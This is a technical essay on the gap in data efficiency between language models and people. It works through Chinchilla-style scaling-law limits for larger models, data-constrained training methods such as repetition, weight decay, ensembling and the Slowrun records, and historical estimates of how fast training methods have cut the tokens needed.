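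In the game experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people took more than ten times as long without the familiar cues, which suggests that the earlier years matter a great deal. In different versions, ladders and monsters became plain blocks, textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on, and gravity pulled sideways. In the hardest version, players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorizing the level. Even then they weren't complete beginners, because they could still see normally and knew that objects don't vanish.

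Machines can do well when the task is narrow enough. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses the predictions to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on a standard set of Atari games was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The gap has closed on that measure, even though the system started without any of a person's earlier experience. But the system does badly at games that need long exploration, and it uses a lot of computation to replay old games and plan new moves.

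Patel argues that earlier experience can't fully explain why people learn quickly, because pretrained models also have earlier experience and still need hundreds of experts for each new skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may also attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would attempt it once or twice.

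Byrnes similarly argues that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. His argument isn't quite conclusive, since a network that could learn so much might be too large to run on a car's computer.

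Patel's comparison is fairer than the one between a teenager and Waymo, because both learners start with a general education. But it measures how much data labs buy, which may be more than their models need. A lab wants its product to work nearly every time for every customer, which nobody expects of a person who has just learned a task.

### Examples in the prompt

Pretrained models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without further training. Given one or two examples of an unfamiliar notation, a good model will often use it correctly. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few examples of a new abstract rule, and models have become much better at these puzzles over the past two years. If this kind of learning counts, models already need only about as many examples as people do for many small skills.

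One reason not to count in-context learning is that it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless someone supplies the examples again. A person who learns a card game usually still knows it the next week.

Models also need a lot of data to acquire the ability to learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models with prompts but found that the models had too little training data for this to work reliably. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the parts of a network responsible for this kind of learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12.5 to 25 times the 200 million tokens of language that Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood.

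The examples may also just bring out what a model already knows. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens of text, filtered to leave out anything taught after the fifth grade of American primary school. Examples in the prompt helped with the maths in that curriculum but did little for more advanced maths, and reinforcement learning didn't help much with the advanced maths either. This looks more like recall than learning, but a ten-year-old might not get far with algebra after a few worked examples either, and we would need to test children to know.

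It seems reasonable to count learning from a prompt when we ask how fast an educated learner picks up something new, but we have to include pretraining when we ask how much data it takes to learn from scratch. It is a mistake to apply one rule to the machine and the other to the person, for example by counting every mile a self-driving car has driven but only a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice.

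### What a fair test would hold fixed

Suppose researchers invented a language and taught it to adults and pretrained models from the same textbook. Both would start with broad general knowledge but no exposure to the language. The researchers would count how many pages each learner needed to reach the same score on new sentences, then repeat the test weeks later without the book to see whether the learning had lasted.

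The models would have read about far more languages than any of the adults, so the two groups' prior experience would differ. But the researchers could at least describe that experience and choose a language unlike any that either group knew. They would also have to limit how many times a model could go through the book and how much practice material it could generate. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, because a pass through a text has no exact human equivalent, but without a limit the result would depend on how much computation the researchers used.

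This would measure the gap for one ability. To predict when that gap would close, researchers would have to repeat the test on new models each year. They could instead use the yearly fall in the tokens needed to reach a given loss, but only if they showed that the tokens needed to learn the ability fall at the same rate.

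## How far would larger models alone close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, but under the standard scaling law, even a model with infinitely many parameters would need only 7 to 9 times less data than a compute-optimal model. Compared with a small model trained on a hundred times the compute-optimal number of tokens, it would need roughly 140 to 180 times less. A typical estimate of the gap between models and people is a factor of 100,000.

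*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that larger models reach any given loss after fewer tokens. The study trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 5% when data was plentiful, but the trend held over six orders of magnitude in model size. Kaplan and colleagues expected still larger models to be more data-efficient.

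### Growing to the size of a brain

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes and rejects an argument that extends that trend to the human brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger, and growing models by another order of magnitude or two might give them human data efficiency. Knoche, who is more sympathetic to the argument, uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which makes the brain 15 times larger.

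Neither ratio tells us how much data the extra parameters would save. For that we need the scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues first estimated the formula's constants from their own training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of those runs by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula and got constants that matched the data better. The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. It had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in its paper, which inflates the predicted data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

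| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The second set also agrees better with practice. It implies that a compute-optimal model should have about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. Their own constants imply about 70.

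### Deriving the limit

Start with a compute-optimal model. With a fixed amount of computation, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. That change shrinks the size penalty, A/N^α, by α percent and raises the data penalty, B/D^β, by β percent. At the best split the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty. This ratio is 0.84 with the first constants and 1.05 with the second, so each penalty accounts for about half of the loss above E.

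Now make the model infinitely large. The size penalty disappears, and we can remove data until the data penalty has grown to fill the space. At that point it is 1 + β/α times what it was, and the loss is back where it started. Because the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the number of tokens has fallen by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The first constants give 1.84^3.51, or 8.5, and the second give 2.05^2.73, or 7.1. Patel's figure of "a factor of ~10" is a little high but close enough for his argument.

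An infinitely large model could therefore need only 2.4 to 2.8 trillion tokens to match a compute-optimal model trained on 20 trillion. Even 2.4 trillion is 12,000 times a person's 200 million.

Growing models to the size of a brain would get about halfway to the limit. A model with 20 times more parameters needs 4.1 to 4.5 times less data to reach the same loss. But training would take over four times as much computation, because the model grows faster than the dataset shrinks, and each later use would take about 20 times as much.

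### Overtrained models

Many models are overtrained, which makes the possible saving look larger. Suppose a model has seen k times the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size. Its data penalty is k^β times smaller than it would be at the optimum, so its size penalty is (β/α)k^β times its data penalty. Repeating the derivation gives a limit of

(1 + (β/α)k^β)^(1/β)

When k is 100, the limit is 144 with the first constants and 179 with the second. The table shows how much less data a larger model would need to reach the same loss.

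| Increase in parameters | Compute-optimal start, Hoffmann's constants | Compute-optimal start, Besiroglu's constants | Overtrained 100-fold, Hoffmann's constants | Overtrained 100-fold, Besiroglu's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.7 | 3.5 | 32 | 48 |
| 20-fold | 4.5 | 4.1 | 47 | 68 |
| 100-fold | 6.0 | 5.3 | 78 | 107 |
| No limit | 8.5 | 7.1 | 144 | 179 |

Most of the saving in the last two columns comes from undoing the overtraining. A compute-optimal model about four times larger would match the overtrained one with 17 to 25 times less data, and would also take less computation to train. A lab could recover this part of the gap whenever it wanted to pay for a bigger model. Increasing the compute-optimal model to infinite size would save only a further factor of 7 to 9, the same as before.

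A k of 100 is realistic only for small models. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. Dividing by the optimum of 20 gives a k of about 94. Epoch AI lists 214 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so its k is about 11 and its limit is about 31. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had only 39 tokens per parameter, so its k is about 2 and its limit is 10 to 12.

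For some models, k depends on how we count parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. If we count all its parameters, it had 22 training tokens for each one, which is almost compute-optimal. If we count only the parameters used for each token, it had 400, which makes it overtrained 20-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that use every parameter for every token, so we can't tell from it which count is right.

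Even the most generous estimate, a 179-fold reduction, would still leave about a 560-fold gap out of the original 100,000-fold. If, for illustration, better methods halved the data requirement every year, they would take nearly 17 years to close the full gap alone. Adding unlimited growth in model size would shorten that to about 9 years if the starting model were overtrained 100-fold, or to between 13 and 14 years if it were compute-optimal.

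### Extending the fits beyond the experiments

These calculations extrapolate the formula far beyond the experiments. A model with 100 trillion parameters would be over 6,000 times larger than the largest one tested, and 200 million tokens is 1/25 of the smallest dataset used, which had 5 billion.

Extrapolation over such distances can go badly wrong. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted this scaling law to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run, the highest and lowest predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But with artificial data, predictions from two fits within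 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

This is a good reason to distrust a precise forecast of a giant model's loss. The limit on data savings is less fragile because it depends only on the two exponents, not on E, A or B. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 0.02 for each exponent. Moving each one up or down by two standard errors gives a limit between about 6 and 9.

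Errors in the parameter counts could change the limit more. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published counts differ by up to 15% from those given by a standard formula, but that this hardly changes the results. They then deliberately added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters per model (the smallest has only 42 million). Across these changes, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481, while β stayed roughly the same. With β at 0.3658, those extremes of α give limits of 17 and 4.7.

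A compute-optimal model would have a limit of 100,000 only if the exponents were tiny, about 0.06 each if they were equal. Ten times more data would then remove only 13% of the data penalty, whereas in the fits it removes about half. Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result therefore holds for any constants near the measured ones.

The formula fits worst for runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, which are the runs most like a brain. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of language has 0.000002 tokens per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar computation. Nobody knows why the losses were so high, and the runs may have gone wrong. If the pattern is real, very large models get even less out of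 a small dataset than the formula predicts.

One omission in the formula favours larger models. The formula describes training in which a model sees most of its text once, so the data penalty reflects both too little text and too few training steps. A lab with little text could train on it many times, although overfitting then becomes a problem. The limit therefore applies only to adding parameters, not to every use of extra computation.

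### Whether the two penalties simply add

The formula also assumes that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 training runs and found that it was false. Extra data helped larger models more. They proposed a formula that raises the sum of the penalties to a power:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

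When γ is 1, the new formula is the same as the old law. In the main fits, γ was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula predicted losses much better for unusual combinations of model size and data. On a second set of runs, its average error for models well beyond the fitted range was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the old law.

This interaction doesn't let size replace more data. Two models with the same loss must have the same sum inside the brackets, whatever γ is. The best split of computation satisfies the same condition as before, so the limit is still (1 + β/α)^(1/β), with new exponents. The four pairs of exponents that Videau and colleagues report give limits of 2.6, 2.7, 7.7 and 8.6. For a model overtrained 100-fold, the limits run from about 80 to 230.

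The 2020 formula from Kaplan and colleagues also raises a sum to a power and gives a similar answer. For their largest model and largest dataset, it implies that an infinitely large model would have needed 3.8 times less data.

The choice of formula matters less for the original experiments. Videau and colleagues found that those runs are much closer to additive, so the old law describes the data behind the figures of 8.5 and 7.1 reasonably well. Their results do show that the limit varies between training setups, but it has stayed below 10 for compute-optimal models in the setups tested so far.

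### What a synapse is worth

Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. Knoche cites Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2021 needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. If all that complexity is useful, counting each synapse as one parameter greatly understates the size of the brain. Byrnes doubts that it is, because a physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, yet the transistor works as an on/off switch in a computer. Beniaguev and colleagues also didn't test how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and that number might be large too.

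However many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, enlarging a compute-optimal model can't reduce the data it needs by more than a factor of 8.5, because that figure already assumes an infinite model. If a synapse is equivalent to 50 parameters, the brain is 1,000 times larger than a frontier model instead of 20 times larger. The reduction from scaling to the brain's size is then a factor of 6.3 to 7.3, instead of 4.1 to 4.5.

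A brain also uses many of its synapses for seeing, moving and keeping the body running. Leaving those out would reduce both the brain size used in the comparison and the predicted saving.

### A very large learner, or a different kind

Knoche argues for the importance of size by comparing evolution with an AI lab. An animal can't get more experience than its lifetime allows, but it can grow more synapses if it can get enough energy to support them. Evolution therefore produced a huge network that learns from very little data. For a lab dividing a computing budget between parameters and text, this would be a very inefficient choice, but it makes sense when data is the scarce resource. Knoche treats size as one of several explanations for human data efficiency, along with prior knowledge and a greater use of planning.

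With Besiroglu's constants, the scaling law predicts a loss of about 3.7 for a brain-sized model with 100 trillion parameters trained on 200 million tokens, compared with about 2.0 for Chinchilla. A model with 100 million parameters could match the brain-sized model's loss after 850 million tokens. Making the model a million times larger would therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of about four, or about eight with Hoffmann's constants.

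People are also bad at predicting tokens, so a high loss alone doesn't show that the brain is unlike a giant language model. But a language model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens, can't do an adult's job. If the scaling law holds at this extreme, a brain-sized model trained on as much text as a person reads wouldn't do much better, so something other than size must account for most of what people can do.

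Size looks more important if we count what people see and hear. Patel estimates that people take in about 100 billion tokens through all their senses, which means models use only 150 to 400 times as much data. Making a heavily overtrained model infinitely large would cut the data it needs by a factor of 144 to 179, which is nearly enough to cover the bottom of that range. This comparison is the most favourable to size, but it requires an infinite model and assumes that a token of sight or sound is as useful for learning as a token of text. It also starts from a small model, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the infinite model would only match the small model's loss.

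Byrnes grants that the idea of brains as enormous language models "hangs together" but thinks it is wrong. Brains keep learning throughout life, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. In his view, brains also plan using a learned model of the world and never learn by pure imitation, whereas a language model does when it trains on human text. The circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

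These differences are real, but Byrnes doesn't say how much data each one saves. A brain could differ from a transformer in all these ways and still owe some of its efficiency to its size. The scaling law is stronger evidence against relying on size, because it applies to the models that labs would be enlarging.

If people are on a different scaling curve, as Patel concludes, the brain might have a smaller B, a larger β or both. A larger β would be especially valuable because its advantage grows with the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues note that β could in theory reach 0.5 for the kind of training they used, well above the 0.28 they measured, and urge researchers to look for ways to raise it. A projection should count the gain from any such method in r, the yearly gain from better methods, and not in m, the saving from larger models.

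## How much can be learned from a fixed text with unlimited compute?

The best published methods learn as much from 100 or 200 million tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 5 to 13 times as much text. Researchers measure this by giving every method the same text and as much computation as it needs, so neither better documents nor faster training gives a method an advantage. These experiments come closer than most to measuring data efficiency alone.

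The amount of text is also close to what a person takes in while growing up. Labs have their own reason to care about learning more from limited text, because the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by only 3%, according to estimates cited by Kim and colleagues.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to spend extra computation is to go through the text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how far this goes. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that read 178 billion tokens once. Further passes helped less and less, and the researchers fitted a formula to the decline:

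D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have the same effect. R* is a fitted constant, about 15. By this formula, four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much text, and sixteen passes to one pass over 10.5 times as much. The multiple stays below 16 however many passes are made.

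The figures for many passes are too optimistic because the loss in the formula can only fall, whereas in practice overfitting eventually makes it rise. Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which that happened. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts every repeated token in full and adds a penalty for overfitting. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to the text.

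They then tested each formula's recommendation for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The older formula's recommended model had 950 million parameters and reached a loss of 2.96 after seven passes over the data. The model recommended by a fuller version of the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 2.88 after three passes.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared training runs that repeated text with single-pass runs instead of relying on a formula. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in models that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. When repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, five passes are equivalent to having three times as much text,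 and ten passes to having 5.5 times as much.

Larger models overfit sooner. Given the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best with about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion did best with fewer than four. When the models saw each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, the loss rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte of text. Shuffling the chunks within each pass made almost no difference.

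Chai and Xiong trained their models without weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorizing by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Weight decay makes a large difference when text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual amount cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

### From one model to infinitely many

Kim and colleagues first trained models on 200 million tokens of web text using a standard recipe, tuning the number of passes over the text and the size of the model. Too many passes raised the loss, and so did too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they got with this recipe was 3.75.

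They then tuned the weight decay. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best settings ranged from 0.8 for their smallest model to 3.2 for their largest. With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss.

This made it possible to estimate what unlimited computation would achieve. Kim and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to their losses:

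loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. The second term is about 0.04 for the largest model trained and would be 0.005 for a model with 10 billion parameters. It would be zero for an infinitely large model, so the estimated limit is a loss of 3.43. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach that loss.

This estimate is fairly reliable, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model had already reached a multiplier of 2.09. Repeating the runs with different random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, which would change the multiplier by about 6%.

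Kim and colleagues next trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they read the text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The paper cites a theoretical explanation: a word can often be predicted from several clues, a single model tends to learn only some of them, and separately trained models learn different ones. Letting each model overfit a little, by using more passes and less weight decay, even lowered the estimated limit for infinitely many of these models from 3.34 to 3.27.

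Finally, they estimated the loss for infinitely many models of infinite size. For each of the four sizes, they fitted a curve to the loss as the number of models grew and noted its limit. They then fitted a second curve to those four limits. This curve levelled off at a loss of 3.17, which gives the multiplier of 5.17. That multiplier is less certain than the 2.29, because any errors in the first four curves carry over into the second fit. The best ensemble they actually trained had a multiplier of 3.75, so the remaining factor of 1.4 comes from extrapolation.

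Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one of them. Kim and colleagues got most of the ensemble's benefit in a single model through distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of the same size trained in the ordinary way. This result leaves open whether the generated text should count as extra data.

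Kim and colleagues also report a much larger multiplier of 17.5 for teaching maths to an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. A combination of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of maths text averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. But the comparison favours the new method, because the 73-billion-token run updated its parameters less often. More frequent updates alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5% on the same 4 billion tokens.

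### The Slowrun records

The Slowrun challenge is a public contest on the same problem, with half as much text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) lists each record with its date and running time. The table places the losses from some of these records on the nanochat curve that Mandal and colleagues published, so every multiplier has the same baseline. A machine here is a server with eight H100 chips. The June entry, q0, is Mandal and colleagues' own run.

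| Date in 2026 | Loss | Data multiplier | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 3.402 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 27 February | 3.264 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 7 March | 3.126 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 19 March | 3.045 | 10.1 | about 88 |
| 23 April | 3.001 | 12.1 | 272 |
| June | 2.987 | 12.9 | no figure |

A figure of 2.4 from early March must have used another baseline, since even the first entry reaches 3.9 on this curve.

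The multiplier's growth slowed sharply. Its doubling time was about 15 days in the first three weeks, about 19 weeks from 19 March to 23 April, and over a year from 23 April until June. The loss fell by 0.36 in the first three weeks and by only 0.06 from then until June.

More computation also accounts for part of the gain. Between 26 February and 23 April, the multiplier roughly tripled while machine-hours rose about 350-fold. The first entry was a single model, but Q Labs describes the 19 March record as an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total.

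A separate track limits each run to one machine for one hour, which shows what better methods can do without more compute. By 26 April, 19 improvements had cut the loss on this track from 3.402 to 3.195, raising the multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1. Each improvement raised the multiplier by about 2.5% on average.

Extrapolating a yearly rate from the first few weeks would be a mistake. Heavy weight decay and ensembling were well known before the contest began, and Kim and colleagues note that their methods mirror techniques from the years when datasets were small. Most labs had stopped using these methods because they had plenty of text. The early burst of progress therefore seems to have come from applying existing ideas, and the later pace is probably a better guide to how fast people find new ones.

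### How q0 works

Ordinary ensembling takes a lot of compute because it trains each model from scratch. Mandal and colleagues found a way to get many different models with less compute. In their main experiment, they trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters each for 128 passes over the data. They divided the training into cycles of two passes. In each cycle, the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, began high and then fell to 8% of its peak. The high rate pushed the model away from its previous solution, and the low rate let it settle into a new one. They saved a snapshot at the end of every cycle, which gave them 128 models from two training runs.

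From the ninth cycle onwards, each snapshot also learned from the one before. Text shows only which token came next, but the previous snapshot gives a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "sofa" nearly as high a probability as "couch", that hints that the two words are similar. Matching these probabilities made up 45% of the training objective.

As a last step, Mandal and colleagues fitted each snapshot's weight in the final average, using about 132,000 tokens that they had kept out of training. When they limited the average to eight snapshots, the method chose only two of the eight with the lowest losses. It chose six others with higher losses because they did more to correct the group's mistakes.

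The paper's results show where the 12.9 comes from. We calculated the multipliers for the single models and for the run without imitation from their losses.

| Method, on 100 million tokens | Passes in total | Loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanochat baseline | 1 | 4.732 | 1 |
| One model with 1.8 billion parameters | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| The same, with more passes | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 |
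| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0 without imitation | 256 | 3.028 | 10.8 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, scaled up | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

The larger model accounts for a factor of 2.3 before any repetition, helped by an improved design that runs some of its layers five times. Repetition and ordinary averaging bring the total to 10, and the new techniques account for the rest. They also save computation, since q0 matched the eight separate models after about 56 passes instead of 256.

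The table also shows why Slowrun's multipliers are so much higher than Kim and colleagues'. Slowrun's baseline model reads its text once, whereas Kim and colleagues' already makes several passes. Measured against the single model with four passes, q0's multiplier falls from 12.9 to about 3.2, close to the 3.75 of Kim and colleagues' best real ensemble, so the two projects seem to have made roughly equal gains in data efficiency.

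The resulting models are still weak. The scaled-up ensemble scored 49% on ARC-Easy, where most questions have four options, and 68% on PIQA, where they have two. These scores show that the lower loss has some practical value, but the tests don't measure whether the model can follow a long argument or learn a new job.

The ensemble also takes a lot of compute to use, because every snapshot has to process every token. The full 128 snapshots gave the lowest loss in the main experiment, though 16 did nearly as well. Kim and colleagues distilled their ensemble into one model, and Mandal and colleagues suggest doing the same but haven't tried it.

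### Diffusion models and repeated text

Some researchers think a different training task would let models learn more from repeated text. Most language models are autoregressive: they learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so a second pass over the text repeats the same prediction problems. A diffusion language model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens, and because the hidden tokens change on each pass, the problems change too.

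In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models make better use of repeated text than autoregressive models and overtake them given enough compute. Ni and colleagues (2025) report a similar crossover in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* and argue that diffusion models learn more from each unique token.

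*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* disputes the explanation and attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens at random, which doesn't require a diffusion model. In its experiments, autoregressive models did as well or better when trained with weight decay and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network or its input.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by adding diffusion-like variety to the training of an autoregressive model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Without any changes, the model's loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to the 28th pass. The best combination lowered it to 3.805 by replacing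 fewer tokens, presenting some passages backwards, and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead.

If Kim and colleagues' loss curves roughly apply here, the total gain is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as much text. But the unmodified model had a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual setting and far below the values Kim and colleagues found best. Some of the gain might disappear in a model that already had strong weight decay.

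The critics seem to have the stronger case. Slowrun entrants may use any method, and none of the records up to early May lists a diffusion model. According to Chen and colleagues, diffusion models also need many steps to generate good text, handle passages of varying length awkwardly, and lack mature software. The variety they bring to repeated text is useful, but an autoregressive model can apparently get most of it too.

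### A constant multiplier or a better exponent

Q Labs calls it "an open empirical question" whether the Slowrun methods would work as well at larger scale. The answer depends on β, the data exponent in the scaling law.

Kim and colleagues' recipes have nearly equal exponents, so their multipliers should stay about the same at any scale. If a new method has a larger exponent than the baseline, its multiplier grows in proportion to D^(β_new/β_baseline − 1), where D is the number of tokens it uses. The table starts from a multiplier of 5.17 at 200 million tokens and uses a baseline exponent of 0.23.

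| Tokens the new method uses | New exponent 0.23 | New exponent 0.24 | New exponent 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| 20 billion | 5.17 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 2 trillion | 5.17 | 7.7 | 85 |

A lab with trillions of tokens would therefore value a better exponent far more than a constant gain. With an exponent of 0.30, it could train on 2 trillion tokens and match a baseline model trained on 170 trillion. None of the fixed-text experiments has yet produced such an improvement.

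A better exponent would help less with matching people, because closing a 100,000-fold gap takes a multiplier of 100,000 at a person's 200 million tokens. In the last column, the multiplier is 85 at 2 trillion tokens but only 5.17 at 200 million. A projection that takes its yearly rate from frontier-sized training runs could therefore overstate progress towards human data efficiency, if the methods behind that rate work better with more text.

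If Kim and colleagues' curves are extended to 20 trillion tokens, the standard recipe would have a loss of 2.0 to 2.1, slightly above its floor of about 1.9. This is a long extrapolation, since their experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens. But if it is roughly right, a method that learned as much from 200 million tokens as the standard recipe would from 20 trillion would have to remove about 93% of the standard recipe's loss above the floor at 200 million tokens. Averaging infinitely many infinitely large models would remove about a third of it.

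## How fast have training methods cut the tokens needed?

Better training methods have probably cut the tokens a language model needs by a factor of 1.1 to 3 a year. The range is wide because most researchers have measured how quickly the need for computation, rather than data, has fallen. To estimate the trend in data from their results, we have to assume how much of each gain came from using less text and how much from using a smaller model, and there is little historical evidence about this.

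### Fitting a trend to old models

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For 231 of them, they had the publication date, parameter count, training dataset size and loss on one of three standard test texts, two from Wikipedia and the third from Penn Treebank.

Suppose a model from 2016 and one from 2020 have the same size and the same amount of training text, but the later one has a lower loss. Neither size nor data can explain the difference, so the fit credits it to better methods. The scaling law then gives the number of extra tokens or parameters that the 2016 model would have needed to catch up. With hundreds of models, a computer can look for the yearly rates that best explain all the losses at once:

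L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods shrink the two penalties. Each year a token becomes as useful as e^(b/β) tokens were the year before, and a parameter as useful as e^(a/α) parameters were. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the product of these two factors is the yearly compute multiplier. The main version leaves out the irreducible loss E because the data were too noisy to estimate it precisely.

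Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7-fold saving each year. They tried about 90 versions of their formula, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a similar median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Progress was somewhat faster after each cutoff year they tried, but only the 2017 cutoff made a large difference, and they didn't consider this strong evidence of a speed-up.

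### What the same fit gives for tokens

In the main version, b is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so better methods shrank the data penalty by about 3.5% a year. Doubling the tokens would have shrunk it by 2.7%, so a year of progress was worth 1.3 doublings of the data, or 2.5 times as many tokens. Parameters became only 6% more effective each year. Taken literally, these estimates imply that nearly all the progress was in data efficiency.

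We shouldn't take this estimate literally, because the 95% interval for b runs from −0.002 to 0.080. With β held at 0.040, that range covers everything from a 5% yearly loss of data efficiency to a 7.4-fold yearly gain, and β is uncertain too. The estimate for parameters could also be zero or negative. Labs were adopting bigger models, more text and better methods at the same time, so the fit can't separate the two rates well, and when a comes out high, b comes out low. Only the combined rate is reasonably well determined.

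The trade-off is easy to see in the other versions that Ho and colleagues report. These yearly multipliers come from dividing their central estimates.

| Version of the fit | Tokens | Parameters | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.5 | 1.06 | 2.6 |
| With an irreducible loss | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Allowing for similar models from the same paper | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| With a separate bonus for transformers | 6.7 | 0.64 | 4.3 |
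| Counting repeated passes over the text | 23 | 0.60 | 14 |

The last row would mean that every year each token became 23 times as useful and each parameter became 40% less useful. That is implausible, but the formula is the same as in the first row. The differences are that D now counts repeated passes and that the fit appears to leave out about 90 models whose number of passes was unknown.

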